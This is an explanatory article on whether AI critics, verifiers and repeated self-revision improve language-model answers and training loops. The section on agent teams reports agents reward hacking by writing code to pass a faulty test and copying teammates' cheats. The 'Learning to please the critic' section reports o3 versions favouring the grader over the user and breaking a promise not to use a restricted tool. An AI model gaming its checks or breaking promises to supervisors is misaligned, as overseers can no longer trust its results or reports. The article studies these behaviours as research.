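In a hypothetical example, a generator gets each of 60 easy problems right 90% of the time and each of 40 hard ones right 5% of the time. The verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones.

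| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 56 | 4 | 40 |
| Unlimited attempts | 73 | 27 | 0 |

Unlimited attempts produce 17 more right answers and 23 more wrong ones than a single attempt. A user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would do better to stop after the first attempt, even if computation were free.

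Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested this way. When the harm was greater still, the best choice could be not to use the model at all. The effect was much more gradual for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

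These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones write far better code. But the ceiling comes from the verifier's mistakes, so it remains with any verifier that, unlike Lean, accepts some wrong answers.

### Revising again and again

Repeated revision has its own limit. Let *u* be the chance that a round of review and revision repairs a wrong answer, and *d* the chance that it spoils a right one. If *A* is the accuracy before a round, the accuracy afterwards is

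*A*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *A*)*u*

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, so that (1 − *A*)*u* = *Ad*. Solving for *A* gives the long-run accuracy:

*u* / (*u* + *d*)

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same limit. Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and this limit by 1 − *u* − *d*, so the accuracy of the first answer eventually stops mattering.

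The example critic from earlier, which caught 60% of wrong answers and raised false alarms on 10% of right ones, had a *u* of 20% and a *d* of about 2.9%. Repeating its review would raise a generator's accuracy from 70% to 74%, then 77%, and eventually 87.5%. A generator that started at 95% would fall to 87.5%. Both end at the threshold above which a single round does harm, because at that accuracy a round corrects as many answers as it spoils on average, so accuracy stops changing.

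This is a serious problem for the task-length argument, which did not account for false alarms. If a generator gets 99% of steps right, one review by this critic would fix a fifth of its errors but spoil 2.9% of the correct steps, and accuracy per step would fall to 96.4%. The longest task with a 50% chance of success would shrink from 69 steps to about 19. The critic would raise accuracy only if it spoiled fewer than about one correct step in 500. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

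In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested repeated revision over an unusually large number of rounds. They had an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solve 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In each round, the model reviewed its latest solution and then wrote a new one, whether or not it had judged the previous one correct. They ran this process 64 times on each problem, with up to 80 rounds per run. Average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 problems.

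A majority vote among 128 separate attempts had given the wrong answer on nine of the problems. The table shows how often the model was right on each of them before revision and in the last ten rounds.

| Problem | Single attempt | After repeated revision | Final majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon | 18.1% | 80.2% | Right |
| Circles in a triangle | 6.3% | 65.3% | Right |
| Sequence of fractions | 7.5% | 40.2% | Right |
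| Point in a pentagon | 0% | 25.2% | Right |
| Lines across a disk | 7.5% | 20.0% | Right |
| Minimum of a function | 3.8% | 6.3% | Wrong |
| Rectangles in a 12-sided figure | 0.6% | 0.2% | Wrong |
| Triples of whole numbers | 0.6% | 0% | Wrong |
| Intersections of two graphs | 0% | 0% | Wrong |

On several of the solved problems, accuracy levelled off well below 100%, as the formula predicts. On the disk problem it levelled off at about 20%, which implies that a round was four times as likely to break a correct solution as to fix a wrong one. On the pentagon problem, accuracy was still rising after 80 rounds. The formula treats *u* and *d* as constant for each problem. A stricter test would be to measure both separately and predict the plateau from them.

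Voting could find the right answer to a problem even when only 20% of the answers were right, because the wrong answers differed from each other. A user who took the result of a single run on the disk problem would be wrong four times out of five. Herd, who cites this experiment in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, suspects that open-ended questions could benefit as much from slightly more sophisticated methods. But open-ended answers are usually too long and varied to put to a vote.

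The repeated checking also used far more computation than the voting. Each of these problems took 64 runs of 80 rounds, which meant over 10,000 calls to the model instead of 128. A single run used about 10 million tokens. Still, more votes alone would probably not have solved the pentagon problem, since none of the 128 separate attempts found the answer.

Liu and colleagues tried Huang and Yang's Olympiad pipeline with the same small model, and it solved only two of the nine problems. The small model's verdicts were so unreliable that the pipeline sometimes gave up too early and sometimes accepted a wrong solution. Ignoring the verdicts worked better, which suggests the best way to use repeated review depends on how good the critic is.

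### Mistakes that spread between agents

All these calculations assume that a rejected error does no further harm, but it may in a team of agents that can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could pass that test only by deliberately writing code that produced the faulty answer, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the problem or submit correct code and fail the test.

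GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. When agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat later cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who read it cheated. Some of them might have cheated without seeing it, since 30 of 68 lone agents did so after being told only that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. Still, a rejected cheat shows the next agent how to pass the test, and in other experiments most agents copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected.

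A single planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no agent accepted or rejected work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

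In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. A critic that objects before anyone approves the work may therefore do much more good than one that reviews it later. A note in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Cheating let the agents pass a test they could not pass honestly. An ordinary bug offers no such reward, so it may spread less.

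Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the copying. In a similar test with the running totals, Sinha and colleagues removed the earlier turns from the conversation, and models that had been repeating their own mistakes made fewer mistakes.

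## Do the gains compound when critics help train models?

If the models don't change, repeated checking stops helping once every critic accepts the remaining errors. Training might remove some of those errors because it changes the models. In a training loop, the critic's verdicts serve as rewards, so the generator learns to produce answers the critic rates highly. The improved generator makes fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes are subtle. The critic then trains on the answers that have been confirmed wrong, and the improved critic helps train the next generator.

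The earlier accept-or-redraw example suggests how fast the gains could compound. Its verifier tripled the odds of a right answer, which raised accuracy on hard problems from 10% to 25%. If the generator learned from training to produce only answers like the accepted ones, and the verifier kept the same error rates, the next three rounds would raise accuracy to 50%, 75% and 90%.

However, a verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can't keep those error rates. After one round, the generator produces only answers that the verifier accepts, so the verifier has nothing left to reject and accuracy stays at 25%. The gains can compound only if the verifier learns to reject answers it used to accept.

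### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument that a loop like this could improve models a great deal. His proposal, iterated amplification, alternates between amplification and distillation. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of a model, and combining the results. Together, the person and the copies should do better than the model alone, though slowly. In distillation, a new model learns to produce the slow system's answers directly. The person then works with copies of the new model, so the next round starts with a more capable model.

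Critique can be part of the amplification step. To check a long proof, for example, the person could ask one copy whether step 12 follows from step 11 and another whether a cited theorem applies.

Christiano compared the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and the network learned to suggest those. The program became far stronger than any human player. But the rules of Go always determine who has won, and most work has no equivalent way to judge the result.

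For the argument to hold elsewhere, people must be able to split hard tasks into parts that the current model can handle, and the combined answers must be better than the model's own in every round. Distillation must also add few new errors. If amplification removes a share *r* of errors and distillation adds errors on a further share *d* of questions, an error rate of *e* becomes

(1 − *r*)*e* + *d*

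and eventually settles at *d*/*r*. With *r* at 50% and *d* at 1%, an error rate of 20% falls to 11%, then 6.5%, and finally 2%. Further rounds can't reduce it unless distillation becomes more accurate or amplification removes more errors.

In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the scheme on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Their models did about as well as models trained directly on the right answers. But the researchers already knew how to split these tasks into parts, and a simple program stood in for the person.

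### Training the critic

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested half of the loop by training a critic while leaving the generator fixed. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The generator answered a mathematics problem, the critic gave a verdict and advice, and the generator revised its answer.

The obvious reward for the critic is whether the revised answer is right. Critics trained this way became too cautious and mostly encouraged the generator to keep its answer. When the researchers gave a larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critics recommended changes too freely, and the generator spoiled more right answers. Neither reward taught the critics to judge both right and wrong answers well, so Xi and colleagues split the training into two stages:

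1. The critic earns a reward only when its verdict on the original answer is correct.
2. The critic also earns a reward when the revised answer is right, while a penalty keeps it from drifting far from the stage-one critic.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter generator scored 36.9% alone. It scored 44.2% with a critic that had only learned from example critiques, and 48.6% with a critic trained in the two stages. The critic's share of correct verdicts rose from 66.5% to 82.8%.

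Repeating both stages raised the generator's score to 51.0%. The first round of reinforcement learning added 4.4 points and the second added 2.4. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the score would level off near 54%, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

Xi and colleagues also compared their pipeline with a majority vote over plain samples. Each run of the pipeline uses three model calls, so they sampled three answers for each run. These answers came from a 7-billion-parameter generator that had itself been trained on the problems with reinforcement learning.

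| Pipeline runs | Score with the trained critic | Plain answers | Score with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.4% | 3 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 59.1% | 6 | 55.0% |
| 4 | 65.9% | 12 | 56.8% |

One run with the trained critic may use more compute than generating three answers, but it beat a vote among twelve answers. A trained critic can therefore improve results more than extra sampling does, which most of the debates between untrained models did not.

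But much of that gain didn't require a separate critic. SCoRe, which trains one model to correct itself, reached 56.5% on the same problems. The generator had started at 45.7%, so SCoRe achieved 10.8 of the pipeline's 12.7 points. This supports the objection by Herd's questioner that a model can be trained to do the check itself. The trained critic also helped a stronger generator less, adding only 1.2 points to a 72-billion-parameter model's score on a 500-problem version of MATH.

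In all these mathematics experiments, the rewards came from answer keys. The critic learned to find errors without imitating a stronger model, but it relied on outside information about which answers were wrong.

### Learning to answer by learning to check

In *Critique-RL*, better critiques helped a generator that never changed. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning to check answers also makes a model better at producing them. The models wrote eight answers to each math problem, and a program compared these with a reference answer. The models then judged a balanced sample of their own right and wrong answers, earning a reward for each correct verdict but none for solving a problem.

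The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The last column shows models that alternated between training to answer and training to check.

| Qwen2.5 model | Trained to answer | Trained to check | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Training a model only to check answers worked about as well as training it to answer, and produced much shorter reasoning. The largest model averaged 1,152 tokens per answer instead of 4,458. When Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in a partly finished solution, the model trained to check was better at recovering from them.

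They conclude that the benefit runs mainly from checking to answering, since learning to answer did not make models better at checking. That is clearer for the smaller models than for the 7-billion-parameter model. When the larger model judged another model's solutions, training to answer raised its accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as high as the 69.5% it reached after training to check.

The alternating version resembles the full loop because the generator's newest answers become the next checking exercises. It beat ordinary training by 0.9 to 2.5 points with the same number of training steps, though the checking phases used extra computation. Chen and colleagues did not test models larger than 7 billion parameters.

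As in *Critique-RL*, the loop depended on outside answers. It also skipped any problem on which all eight of the model's answers were wrong, because the model could usually learn little from them. Such a loop improves performance on problems the model sometimes solves, but gives it no direct practice at checking those it never solves.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

A program can't check a proof against an answer key, so a critic has to judge the argument itself, which is harder. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built a complete training loop for proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

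They began with 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. If the expert gave *s* and the verifier gave *s*′, its reward was

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A verifier could earn this reward by correctly scoring a bad proof as 0 while describing a fault that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's critiques, and used the ratings to train a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real and whether they justified the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented fault earned little.

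The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that gave these ratings had also supplied part of the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly.

The generator's training addressed another problem. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Its new reward was

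0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score depended on how close the generator's mark was to the verifier's and the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. A generator that wrote a fatally flawed proof and rated it perfect would earn 0, but it could earn 0.24 if it described the flaws accurately. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earned 1, so the best strategy was to find and fix the flaws before finishing.

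As the generator improved, its errors became harder for both the verifier and people to find. To label new proofs, the researchers had the verifier examine each one many times:

1. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks that analysis several times, and a majority must confirm it.
2. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the same lowest score, that score becomes its label.
3. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a score of 1.
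4. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

Shao and colleagues then used these labels to train a better verifier. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labelling entirely. They say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no error rate.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 in the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier.

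These results depend on a lot of computation after training. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each of them 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Huang and Yang's pipeline also solved five of the six Olympiad problems, using ordinary models without further training. Shao and colleagues do not report results after each round of training, so we can't tell whether the gains grew, shrank or stayed level. But we do know from their experiment that a loop can run for at least two rounds without new human labels and end with a very strong model.

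### Why the gains level off

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives equations for how a self-improvement loop slows down. In the experiments, a model (the "solver") writes 16 answers to each question, scores them itself, discards those with low scores, and trains on the remaining answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The training uses no answer key.

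Their measure is uncertainty, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. Lower values count as better. If *U_s* is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer and *U_v* that of the selected answer, the gap is *G* = *U_s* − *U_v*. Both values improve at a rate that depends on the gap:

d*U_s*/d*t* = −*α*(*kG* − *b*)

d*U_v*/d*t* = −*β*(*kG* − *b*)

Here *t* is training time, *α* and *β* set how quickly the solver and verifier improve, and *k* and *b* are constants. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

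d*G*/d*t* = −(*α* − *β*)(*kG* − *b*)

If the solver improves faster than the verifier, so that *α* exceeds *β*, the gap shrinks exponentially towards *b*/*k*. Progress then stops, and the solver's final uncertainty is

*U_s*(∞) = *U_s*(0) − [*α*/(*α* − *β*)] × [*G*(0) − *b*/*k*]

For example, suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 1.0 and the verifier's at 0.7, the solver's falls twice as fast as the verifier's, and the gap between them stops closing at 0.1. The solver's uncertainty then levels off at 0.6. If the verifier's uncertainty had started at 0.6, the solver's would have leveled off at 0.4.

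The formula also predicts much larger gains when *β* is close to *α*, because the fraction *α*/(*α* − *β*) grows without limit as *β* approaches *α*. If the two are equal, the gap never closes and the solver keeps improving at a constant rate. DeepSeek's labelling procedure is meant to keep the verifier improving in this way. But even then the equations can't hold forever, because uncertainty can't fall below zero.

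In the experiments, the gains did slow down. After ten passes through the training questions, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on them had risen from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy had risen from 36.0% to 49.2% on MATH and from 63.1% to 88.7% on GSM8K. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty.

This supports the predicted plateau less strongly than it may appear to. Sun and colleagues fitted the curves to the same ten passes the curves were meant to explain, and many other flattening curves would probably fit well too. A stricter test would estimate the constants from the first few passes and then predict where accuracy stops rising.

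Lower uncertainty also doesn't always mean better answers. With one scoring method, two older Phi models became more certain on MATH while their accuracy began to fall. Sun and colleagues suspect that training included wrong answers to which the models assigned high probability. The loop also made answers less varied. After training, the models were more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but slightly less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

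### Where new information comes from

Those gains of 13 to 26 points show that a closed loop, one with no outside check, can still improve a model. The loop teaches the model to give answers that it could already recognise as good, but cannot correct a mistake that every critic in the loop accepts.

Training can reinforce an error that the models share, whereas fixed models would only fail to catch it. If DeepSeek's generator, verifier and meta-verifier all accepted the same false theorem, proofs that relied on it would receive full marks, and training would make them more common. The labelling procedure would also mark those proofs as correct, so the next verifier would learn from false labels.

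The loop can correct the error only with information that its models lack. A test can show that a program crashes, and an experiment can show that a predicted effect doesn't occur. A proof checker such as Lean would reject the false theorem because no valid proof of it exists. These checks don't have to be more capable than the models, but they cover only what someone has tested or stated formally.

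A better model can also supply information. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the answers that their small models had selected with answers from DeepSeek-V3, which scored 60.5% on MATH and 91.2% on GSM8K. On MATH, this raised Llama's final accuracy by 3.4 points and Phi-4-mini's by 1.2. On GSM8K, where both models already scored nearly as high as DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4-mini gained 0.1 points and Llama lost 0.8. Whether the new answers came early or late in training made little difference.

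### Learning to please the critic

When a critic helps train a generator, the generator may learn to produce whatever the critic rewards, even if its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning.

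The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI could not simply tell a model what its grader wanted, because it might have recognised the test. They instead fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and the user preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If *f* is one of the styles, the measure is

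grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants it) − (rate of *f* when the other party wants it)

A model that ignored both parties would score 0, and one that always followed the grader would score 1. The gap generally grew during training, while gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less.

A more serious test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

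| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that training had improved it.

These results come from an unreleased line of models, and the size of the trend varied between tasks. Højmark and colleagues also studied beliefs about graders in general, not a loop in which a critic model gives the rewards. But their finding suggests that in such a loop, a generator that learns how its critic judges could also learn where the critic is lenient. Each error the two models share would then become an easy way to earn a reward.

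This would not show up in the critic's own scores, so an independent grader's scores are stronger evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-competition problems, but the marks came from the verifier that had trained it. The mathematicians' grading of its Olympiad and Putnam proofs is better evidence. Xi and colleagues' experiment with news summaries also lacked an independent grader, because one model's scores both trained the critic and measured the improvement.

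### AI research as a larger loop

The largest loop of this kind would be AI research. If models help researchers build better models, those models can help more with building the next ones. Researchers' experiments provide an outside check on this loop, because they can prove every model in it wrong.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how far the company's own research has moved in this direction. It reports that agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than people. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still judged which ideas and results to pursue.

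OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of tasks involving complex code for running models. This fits the idea that checking work is easier than producing it, though the two kinds of task may differ in many other ways.

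These figures are good evidence that AI is automating a growing part of AI research. They don't show how much of the change comes from critics, since the agents also write code, fix infrastructure and run experiments, and over the same period the models improved and more computing power became available. To measure how much critics contribute, OpenAI would have to compare similar projects with and without them.

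Faster checking also speeds up only part of the work. If checking takes a fifth of a project's time and critics make it ten times as fast, the whole project becomes about 22% faster. Critics could save more time if they stopped flawed experiments from starting, and less if people had to investigate many false alarms.
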